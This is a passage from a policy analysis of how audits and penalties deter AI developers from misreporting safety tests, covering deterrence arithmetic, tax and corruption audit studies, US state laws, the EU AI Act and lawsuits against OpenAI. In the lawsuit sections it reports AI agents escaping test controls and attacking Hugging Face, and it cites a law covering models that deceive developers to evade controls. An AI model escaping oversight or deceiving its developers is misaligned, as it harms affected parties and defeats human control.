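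A more serious difficulty is that the penalty falls on the company, while an individual decides what goes into a system card. Suppose a manager in the illustrative company will receive $3 million in shares if the model launches on time. If the fraud were discovered, she would lose a career worth $10 million to her. At a detection probability of 10.1%, her expected loss is about $1 million, so she can expect to gain from misreporting even though her employer cannot. She may also have moved to another company by the time anyone checks. A penalty on the company deters her only if the company can pass it on to her, for example by withholding shares until later audits are complete.

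The fact that a company is made up of individuals can sometimes strengthen deterrence instead, because a misreport usually requires several of them to keep quiet. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 2% chance of telling someone outside, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That is higher than the 12.6% chance that the auditor in the example finds the misreport. The 2% is illustrative, and loyal colleagues don't make these decisions independently. But a chief executive who is thinking about omitting a test has to consider how many engineers ran it, because any of them could reveal the omission.

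Penalties for lying have the least effect on people who have deceived themselves. An engineer who badly wants a model to be safe can sincerely conclude that an alarming run was a glitch, and because she doesn't know her conclusion is false, the penalty doesn't threaten her. Having an outsider correct her works better. The prospect of an audit may still help somewhat. If she knows an auditor will later ask why she discarded a run, she has a reason to write down her rule for discarding runs before she sees the results, and a rule fixed in advance constrains both self-deceived and dishonest engineers.

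The condition is best used as a warning of weak deterrence. If the expected penalty, p × F, is far below the gain, g, the public is relying on the consciences of people under commercial pressure. If it is above g, a badly paid manager or an optimistic engineer may still misreport, but the company as a whole cannot expect to gain from it.

### What happened when governments audited more

No one has tested whether audits deter misreporting by frontier AI developers, and there are so few developers that randomly auditing some and not others would prove little. The evidence comes from studies of village officials, taxpayers, mayors, criminals and ordinary listed companies.

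Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran the most direct test of whether more auditing reduces cheating. He studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with government grants, typically about $8,800 each. Officials in 283 randomly selected villages learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would inspect the project. For the rest, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. Afterwards, engineers estimated what each village had actually spent by digging core samples to measure the materials, checking local prices and asking villagers what wages they had received. On average, these estimates could not account for 24% of the money that villages claimed to have spent. The announced audits reduced this missing spending by about eight percentage points.

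That is a substantial effect, but almost 20% of the money still went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The four factors may explain why. Olken raised the share examined to 100% but left the other three roughly unchanged. The auditors mostly found procedural problems rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare, although the auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting. Some of the corruption may also have changed form, since officials in audited villages gave more project jobs to their relatives.

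Olken also tried inviting villagers to meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but overall missing spending did not measurably fall. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. Similarly, users of an AI product are more likely to complain about a model that refuses harmless requests than to look for a missing test on biological weapons.

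The direction of Olken's result probably carries over to AI developers, but there is no reason to expect the same eight-point effect. A village official handling a few thousand dollars has to face neighbours who use the road, while most of an AI company's customers never meet its safety staff. The company can also spend far more on concealment. Sensitivity is likely to be a bigger problem in AI than it was in Java, because engineers know how much gravel a road should contain but nobody has an equally good independent measure of how dangerous a model is.

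A Brazilian study gives some idea of how much follow-through on audits matters. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those that had not. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. They then fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data and attributed most of the reduction to officials' belief that corruption now carried greater risks besides losing votes, such as prosecution.

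Past audits of Brazilian municipalities reduced later corruption by 8%, which is modest given that these municipalities had actually been audited. The reduction came mostly from fear of legal penalties rather than of losing elections. That finding should transfer to frontier developers better than the number, because developers don't stand for election. Brazil has thousands of municipalities, so it makes sense to audit a few at random. With only a handful of developers, an auditor can visit all of them every year and should randomly select which records to inspect.

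### What taxpayers did when they expected an audit

Like a system card, a tax return is filled in by someone who knows things the reader doesn't. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and left the rest unaudited. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

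Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the tax authority, and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the past audits and the threatening letters raised self-reported income. Neither affected income with a third-party record, where there was almost no evasion to deter. This evidence suggests that taxpayers who don't cheat are mostly unable to, rather than unwilling.

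This study has the most useful lesson for AI because it concerns how information reaches the authority more than taxpayers' character or wealth. Nearly all safety claims today are self-reported. An outside tester who sent scores straight to a regulator, or a cloud company that reported how much computing power a developer had used, would have the same role as the Danish employer. The parallel is imperfect for the very richest firms. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to contradict it, and a large customer can put more pressure on a supplier than a Danish employee can on her payroll department.

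Minnesota's results are less encouraging. In January 1995 the state told 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Coleman (1996), in *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*, a report for the state's revenue department, found that people with incomes up to $100,000 paid on average $87 more tax than a control group that had received no letter, a rise of about 6%. The sample contained extra people whom the department considered likely to evade, and adjusting for that reduced the increase to $41, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The response came mainly from people with business or farm income who paid estimated tax during the year. They paid $186 more, compared with $36 for the others. Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, also found no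 statistically significant effect among people without such income, which fits the Danish pattern.

Some people with incomes above $100,000 responded to the letter by reporting less tax. According to the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders*, the tax liability reported by this income group "fell sharply" compared with the control group. But Coleman found an average drop of $288, with a standard error of nearly $2,500, so the dollar estimate is almost useless. A test that ignores the size of extreme changes did find a negative effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. However, 21% of the high earners who got the letter declared additions to their income, compared with 13% of the control group. Coleman called the response "mixed", which seems fairer than saying that reported tax "fell sharply".

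Still, the wrong-way reaction matters because wealthy taxpayers with advisers and complicated finances are the closest thing in these experiments to a frontier developer. Slemrod pointed out that most of this group already had an accountant, so hiring one in response to the letter does not explain the reaction. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggested a model in which an audit is a negotiation, which gives taxpayers a reason to report a low figure at the start.

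Reviews of AI safety reports can go through several rounds too, as METR's review of Anthropic's report did in 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic inflated its first draft, but a developer that expected to lose nothing by withdrawing a claim could start with the boldest one it thought the auditor might accept. To prevent this, the auditor could keep a dated copy of the first draft and treat a knowing falsehood in it as misreporting, even if the developer later withdrew it.

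The Minnesota experiment also offers evidence on whether people respond to anything besides penalties. The department sent about 20,000 taxpayers a letter saying that, contrary to what many Minnesotans believed, most people pay honestly. Reported income and taxes rose modestly. Another 20,000 received a letter about the schools and health care that taxes pay for, which had no comparable effect. Coleman conceded that some recipients may have read either letter as a hint that an audit was coming, so this is only weak evidence that social norms affect reporting. If the norm effect is real, it could encourage either honest reporting or misreporting among frontier AI developers, because there are so few of them that each can see what the others get away with.

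### Certainty, severity and corporate fraud

For a risk-neutral developer, a 10% increase in the probability of being penalized (p) deters as much as a 10% increase in the penalty (F). Becker mentioned a widespread belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment. In his model, that can be true only of offenders who like risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to an increase in the punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction.

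Nagin (2013) reviewed research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime much more effectively than a more severe punishment. He also concluded that making long prison sentences longer adds little deterrence. The evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment after arrest deters crime is weaker.

Most of this research is about street crime, which people often commit on impulse and without knowing the sentence. A company's lawyers will know the maximum fine before a launch, so the severity of the penalty should matter more to a developer than to a car thief. But managers with large share awards gain a great deal if a gamble succeeds and lose only part of what the company loses if it fails. That can make them behave like people who enjoy risk, and Becker's own model implies that spending on detection works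 better on such people. Given Nagin's findings, the evidence slightly favours better detection over harsher penalties for AI developers.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of frauds at large companies are detected in normal times. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its client Enron turned out to be a fraud, and its other clients then came under unusually close scrutiny, which made hidden frauds more likely to surface. More frauds surfaced at these companies than elsewhere, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales inferred the normal detection rate from the difference. The true rate is probably lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

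These were large, rich and well-advised firms, so they resemble AI developers more closely than villages or taxpayers do. If a third of misreports came to light in the illustrative example and 80% of those led to the penalty, p would be about 27% and the expected penalty $320 million, well over twice the earlier figure. But the one-third includes discoveries by employees, journalists and investors as well as auditors. It also comes from financial reporting, where companies must follow detailed accounting rules and be audited every year. AI safety reporting has no equally settled rules, so the example's 12.6% chance that an auditor finds a misreport may be too high. Dyck and his co-authors estimate that, even under financial regulation, about one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud each year.

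## The penalties that exist for false safety claims

The developer in the previous section's example stood to lose $1.2 billion if its false report was discovered. California's law for frontier developers caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's will cap them at $3 million. A single fine under the European Union's AI Act could reach $1.2 billion, and penalties under older laws against deceiving customers could add up to a similar amount if a court counts enough violations.

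### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It forbids them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model.

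The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a false statement, a missing report, a failure to report a critical incident within 15 days, and a failure to follow the company's own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

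A developer reports truthfully when p ≥ g/F, where p is the detection probability, g the gain from misreporting and F the penalty. With the illustrative gain of $100 million and a fine of $1 million, p would have to be at least 10,000%, which is impossible. A developer that was certain to be caught would still keep $99 million after paying the fine. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the maximum penalty for that violation would be $1 million.

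An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. That would also have been too little to deter a misreport worth $100 million to the developer. The amendments that changed the maximum also exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely but carelessly called a test environment sealed could still be liable. The exemption makes an honest developer less likely to pay a penalty, but it also gives a dishonest one a possible defense in court.

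SB 53 covers a narrow range of dangers. A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A false claim that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers would fall outside the law. The duty to report incidents is narrower still. If a model escapes from a test environment without causing injury or catastrophic damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

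The law does not require an outside audit. A large developer has to describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it would comply even if they were hardly involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that there is "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A company that redacts a published document has to keep the unredacted information for five years, which should help investigators.

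### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows SB 53, with the same ban on false statements and the same good-faith exemption. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens cannot sue. For a $100 million gain, p would have to be 10,000% for a first violation and about 3,300% for a later one. New York does not require an audit either.

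The RAISE Act's original maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed for much lower penalties, and the journal described the remaining stakes as "modest".

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The act sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House passed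 the bill by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the auditor's task as verifying that the developer complies with its safety framework. A framework normally covers how a company tests its models, so an auditor could reasonably ask to see every test run. But an auditor who interpreted the task more narrowly, and only checked that the company had held the right meetings and signed the right forms, could miss a discarded result.

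Illinois also has civil penalties, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. If a violation in Illinois also costs between $1 million and $3 million, the fine would not deter a misreport worth $100 million to the developer, even if the audit made detection certain. The audit would have to deter misreporting mainly through its published report, which customers, investors and prosecutors elsewhere can read.

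California legislators have considered auditing too. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let private bodies approved by the state certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, included a fine for developers that could be used as F.

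### The European Union's AI Act

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an assumed turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, so p must be at least 8.3%.

The fine deters less well at smaller companies. At a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $60 million, which would not deter a misreport that gains the company $100 million, even if detection were certain. The maximum fine only matches that gain once turnover reaches about $3.3 billion. The Commission must also keep the fine proportionate to how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If the developer with $40 billion in turnover expected to be fined a quarter of the maximum, the probability of detection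 would have to be 33% to deter the same misreport.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine providers that deliberately or negligently breach their duties under it, or that give the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. A developer that lied in such a response would clearly risk a fine. If the same lie appeared only in a blog post, the Commission would probably have to connect it to another duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, before it could fine the developer.

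The act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a reluctant developer could exploit it. The evaluators' role does not include checking whether the company has reported its own tests honestly, so the European system combines a large fine with only a limited audit.

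### California's suit against OpenAI

Prosecutors can also use laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, alleging that they created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). That law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

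California accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety testing. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company said it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though International Business Times UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or knew its assurances were false, because a statement can break the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to mislead the public.

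Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the illustrative developer had to surrender its $100 million gain and pay a $1 million fine, the detection probability needed to deter it would fall from an impossible 10,000% to 100/101, or about 99%. That is still far too high to expect from any auditor. It stays so high because a developer that loses only slightly more than it gained when caught can expect to profit from even a small chance of escaping.

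The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office opened a formal inquiry in September and then subpoenaed information about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered detailed questions.

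Besides objecting that the state had singled it out, OpenAI says it was transparent with the Attorney General and responded to his requests, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Both accounts of the subpoena may be partly true, since a company can respond to every request and still hand over very little. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

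### How courts count violations

The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. With two defendants, the total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents against each, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers against each.

Courts sometimes find very large numbers of violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the penalties could total billions, according to the University of Auckland's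 *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026).

The table shows how many violations would be needed to deter a misreport worth $100 million, both if detection were certain and at the 10.1% detection probability from the previous section. The gain, turnover and detection probability are illustrative.

| Law | Maximum per violation | Violations needed if detection is certain | Violations needed at 10.1% |
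|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 100 | 993 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 34 | 332 |
| Florida's deceptive-practices law | $10,000 | 10,000 | about 99,000 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, two defendants | $5,000 in all | 20,000 | about 198,000 |
| EU AI Act, $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | 1 | 1 |

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a developer repeated one false test result in a system card, a blog post and a letter to the state, a court might find one violation or three. It seems unlikely to find 993, because large developers publish only a few such documents a year. A count of 198,000 violations is easier to reach under a consumer law, since a popular chatbot has far more users than that. The New York figures are based on a penalty of $3 million for every violation after the first, even when the attorney general brings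 them all in one case. The act does not make clear whether that penalty would apply within a single case.

A developer deciding what to publish cannot know how a court will count violations. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a court would impose the $5 billion penalty and a 90% chance of $400,000. The expected penalty is about $500 million, so p would have to be 20%. Legislators could make the penalty more predictable by stating what counts as a separate violation, for example each false document or each week that it remains uncorrected. At $1 million per violation, though, even penalties that accrue weekly would take almost two years to reach $100 million.

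### Costs beyond the fine

A court order can cost a developer more than any of the American fines. Uthmeier has asked a court to bar OpenAI, for now, from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversees the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would in effect require an audit. In the illustrative example, the developer misreported to avoid a delay that would have cost it $100 million. At the same weekly cost, a halt twelve times as long would cost $1.2 billion. An injunction also has an advantage over a fixed fine because it costs a developer most when a launch is most valuable and the temptation to misreport is strongest.

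Personal liability can deter the people who make the decisions. Florida's suit names Sam Altman as well as five OpenAI companies, and seeks damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The manager described in the previous section, who gained from misreporting even though her employer did not, might be less willing to misreport if she expected to be sued personally. But a chief executive is easier to sue than the employee who chose which test runs to publish.

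Securities law becomes more important once a developer sells shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, and SpaceX, which owns the AI model Grok, listed its shares that month (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Investors in a listed company can sue if it misleads them about something important to the value of its shares, which might well include a failed safety test.

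The fall in the share price could be much larger than any fine. If a company worth $500 billion lost 2% of its value when a false report came to light, its owners would lose $10 billion. But much of that fall might reflect the bad test result, and would have happened even if the company had reported it honestly. Only the rest is a penalty for lying. If the rest were a fifth of the fall, or $2 billion, p would have to be 5%. All these figures are illustrative.

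Customers may also leave. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. If customers who account for 5% of the illustrative developer's $40 billion turnover left for a year, and half of that revenue would have been profit, the developer would lose $1 billion and p would have to be 10%. But customers are less likely to leave if rivals are no better, and a buyer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack might not find a rival with a clean record. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models, as TRT Haber notes.

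Insurance can weaken or strengthen deterrence. If a policy covers losses from a false safety claim, the insurer pays part of the penalty, so the developer loses less. But policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, and an insurer that discovers false safety results in an application may refuse to pay. A developer that expects to lose its coverage if a false claim is discovered has another reason to be honest.

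These costs can make F large enough to deter a $100 million misreport, but they are harder to calculate than 3% of turnover. They also depend on the misreport becoming public. A regulator who settled a case privately might collect the fine but spare the developer the larger losses.

### Federal law and the White House Accord

The federal government has done less than the states. Nobody can be fined under the FRONTIER Act unless the bill becomes law. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but an investigation does not establish wrongdoing.

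In the same month, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, together with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "statement of principles" under which the companies would voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it also covers an external auditor and a board committee. A company that signed and then dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but no law, so the accord adds no fine to F. However, a developer that falsely told customers it was keeping the promise might be liable for deceiving them.

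Federal action could also remove penalties. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order's several ways of challenging those laws, including through the Federal Trade Commission. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A developer that expects the state laws to be invalidated will take their fines less seriously.

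### Should audits be voluntary?

Trump regards self-policing as the best balance between progress and safety. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed out that developers carry enormous liabilities if their models do damage, which is a reason to rely on liability. Liability would work if a model broke into a company and left it with a large bill, but it works less well for a false test result that never leads to an accident, because nobody has a loss to sue over. After a catastrophe, the damage might be far more than the developer could pay.

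Hochul complained that New York's original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general too much freedom to decide which risks were unreasonable. The amendments largely answer these objections, because New York will now penalise false statements, missing reports and broken commitments, which are easier to define. But if a state fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, a cautious lawyer will advise them to promise as little as possible.

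The argument for mandatory audits is strongest for deterrence, because a developer that plans to misreport can decline a voluntary audit or end the arrangement before the year it has something to hide. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Some industry groups still oppose mandatory audits, but MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the framework emerging from the three state laws as the basis for a national standard.

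Compulsory audits would achieve little, however, if fines stayed at their current level and the findings stayed private. California came close to requiring audits in 2024, when the State Assembly considered amendments to a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have made them compulsory from 2028, but the governor vetoed the bill. Its replacement, SB 53, requires no audits, and its fine was eventually cut to a tenth of the one first proposed, so California gave up both a higher chance of detection (p) and a larger fine (F). Illinois has since adopted the annual audit, and the EU has a fine large enough to matter. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion that faced both the Illinois audit and the EU fine would be in roughly the same position as the illustrative developer, for which honesty was the better choice by $21 million.

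## Audits that see only part of a developer's activity

The illustrative developer has a $21 million margin in favour of honesty if it faces the average detection probability of 10.1%. But if it knows what the auditor can examine, it can misreport where detection is less likely.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose the developer carries out 200 safety-relevant activities a year, such as test runs, internal deployments and responses to incidents. The audit frame lists 120 of them, and the auditor has time to examine 36. All numbers about this developer are illustrative.

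If k of the N activities in the frame contain a misreport and she draws n activities at random, the chance that her sample includes exactly x misreports is

P(x) = C(k, x) × C(N − k, n − x) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when someone draws from a list without drawing the same item twice. Her chance of drawing at least one misreport is 1 − P(0).

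With one misreport in the frame, that chance is 36/120, or 30%. With three, she misses them all only if all three are among the 84 activities she leaves out, so her chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (84 × 83 × 82) / (120 × 119 × 118) = 66%

A misreport that needs supporting falsehoods is therefore much easier to catch. A developer that deletes a bad test run may also have to alter the computing log and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. The auditor would have to examine 114 of the 120 activities to have a 95% chance of drawing the only false record, but 76 would be enough to draw at least one of three.

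If all 36 activities turn out to be in order, the auditor can be fairly confident that misreporting inside the frame is not widespread, provided she is good at recognising it. If there were nine misreports, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be less than 4%, but with only two it would be 49%. A financial auditor can often accept that risk because a couple of false invoices seldom change a large company's accounts much, but in a safety audit the one false record might be the test on biological weapons.

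She also has to recognise a misreport when she sees it. If she recognises each one with probability s, independently of the others, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − [P(0) + P(1) × (1 − s) + P(2) × (1 − s)² + …]

At a sensitivity of 70%, the auditor has a 21% chance of catching a single misreport and a 51% chance of catching at least one of three. The 51% is probably too high, because she may miss several misreports for the same reason. If one altered script produced all three false records, and she would detect either all of the ones she examined or none, her chance would be 46%.

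A penalty follows 80% of her findings. A single misreport inside the frame therefore leads to a penalty with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 16.8%. With a penalty of $1.2 billion, the expected penalty is about $202 million, about twice the $100 million the developer would gain.

### When the developer chooses where to misreport

On those terms, the developer would be foolish to misreport activity the audit covers. Only leaks and accidents can expose a misreport about the rest. Let q be the chance that a leak or accident exposes the misreport and a penalty follows. If q is 3%, the expected penalty is $36 million.

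Moving an activity out of the frame may cost something. The developer might have to pay a contractor to run the tests, or keep a separate team that works without the company's usual tools. If this costs m, the developer's choices have the following expected values:

- Honest reporting: 0
- Misreporting inside the frame: g − p × F
- Misreporting outside the frame: g − m − q × F

Here g and F are the gain and the penalty, as before, while p now covers only misreports inside the frame. Honesty is the best choice only if neither kind of misreporting has a positive value, which requires both

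g ≤ p × F and g ≤ m + q × F

The audit easily deters misreporting on tests the auditor can see, since the developer would gain $100 million but expect to lose $202 million in penalties. If the developer can move the test out of the auditor's view at a cost of m, it stays honest only if m is at least $64 million. If moving the test cost $10 million, the developer would expect to make $54 million by misreporting. The audit would then have led it to spend $10 million without making its published results more accurate.

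The auditor can't solve this by examining more activities inside the frame. If she examined all 120, p would rise to 56% and the expected penalty to $672 million, but m + q × F, the expected cost of misreporting outside the frame, would not change. Raising q from 3% to 8.3%, for instance by making it safer for employees to speak up, would deter the misreport even if moving it outside the frame cost nothing. With q still at 3%, the penalty would have to be $3.3 billion to have the same effect.

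Widening the frame deters misreporting only if it covers every hiding place that would be profitable to use. Suppose the developer could hide the test in a project for internal use at a cost of $5 million, with a contractor for $30 million, or in a foreign subsidiary for $90 million. If the auditor added internal projects to the frame, the developer would switch to the contractor and still misreport, though its expected profit would fall from $59 million to $34 million. If the auditor added contractors too, only the subsidiary would be left, and using it would cost the developer more than it gained. A regulator who stopped after the first addition might wrongly conclude that wider coverage doesn't work.

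The cost per launch of moving activity out of auditors' view may also fall with repetition. A secret testing operation that costs $120 million would be a bad investment for one launch, but spread over four launches it costs $30 million each, which makes misreporting profitable again.

### When misconduct is hard to move

The calculation assumes that the developer knows where the frame ends, that a misreport is worth as much outside the frame as inside it, and that nothing inside the frame is evidence of activity outside it. It also leaves out leaks about activity inside the frame. Including them at the same 3% would raise p to 19.3%, giving the developer more reason to move misreports outside it.

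Some activities are much harder to move out of an auditor's view than others. A large training run occupies a lot of computing equipment for a long time, so it would be difficult to hide from an auditor who has seen the company's computing bills. A single safety test may need only a few machines for an afternoon, so m could be close to zero for tests. An audit that covers only part of a developer's activity is therefore probably better at deterring lies about how the developer trained a model than lies about how it tested the model.

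Uncertainty about the frame can restore deterrence. Suppose the developer must decide where to misreport before it knows which 120 of its 200 activities the auditor can choose from. If every activity has the same 60% chance of being in the frame, the detection probability is 10.1% wherever the developer misreports. The expected penalty is then $121 million, and honesty is again the better choice. The average detection probability is the correct figure here because the developer can't pick an activity where detection is less likely.

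Hidden activity can also leave traces in records that are on the auditor's list. For example, a budget may include a test that was left off the list. Suppose the auditor has a 30% chance of drawing the budget and, if she does, a 30% chance of noticing the anomaly, which is less obvious than a false test result. With the usual 80% chance that a penalty follows, this adds 7.2 percentage points to the developer's risk. Together with the 3% from leaks, the chance of a penalty is about 10%, and the expected penalty is $120 million. One visible trace would be enough to deter the developer even if m were zero.

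Finally, developers may gain less from misreporting work that an audit doesn't cover. If customers learn to ask whether an auditor could have examined the evidence for a claim, results from tests not listed for audit will persuade fewer of them.

### Who decides what the auditor examines

The table compares four ways of setting the audit's scope, assuming moving an activity costs the developer nothing. All figures are illustrative.

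| How the scope is set | Expected penalty within the scope | Expected penalty outside it | Developer's best result from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer lists 120 activities, auditor draws 36 of them | $202 million | $36 million | Gains $64 million |
| Developer lists 120 activities, auditor examines them all | $672 million | $36 million | Gains $64 million |
| Auditor announces beforehand which 36 of the 200 she will examine | $672 million | $36 million | Gains $64 million |
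| Auditor draws 36 of the 200 at random, after the fact | $121 million | Nothing is outside | Loses $21 million |

Drawing at random from all 200 activities produces the lowest expected penalty within the scope, yet it is the only arrangement that deters the developer. It takes no more of the auditor's time than drawing 36 from the developer's list, and less than a third of the time needed to examine the whole list. But it requires a right of access to everything and some assurance that the list of 200 is complete.

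A developer that sets the scope can leave out its worst activities, and if it also picked the 36 files, it could keep misreports about the remaining activities out of the sample. Air-quality regulation provides an example of people under scrutiny controlling the measurements. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with such signs in 14 metropolitan areas. That is a small minority of the country's metropolitan areas, but a developer has subtler options than switching off a monitor. It might, for example, give the auditor every record from its public models and none from its internal ones.

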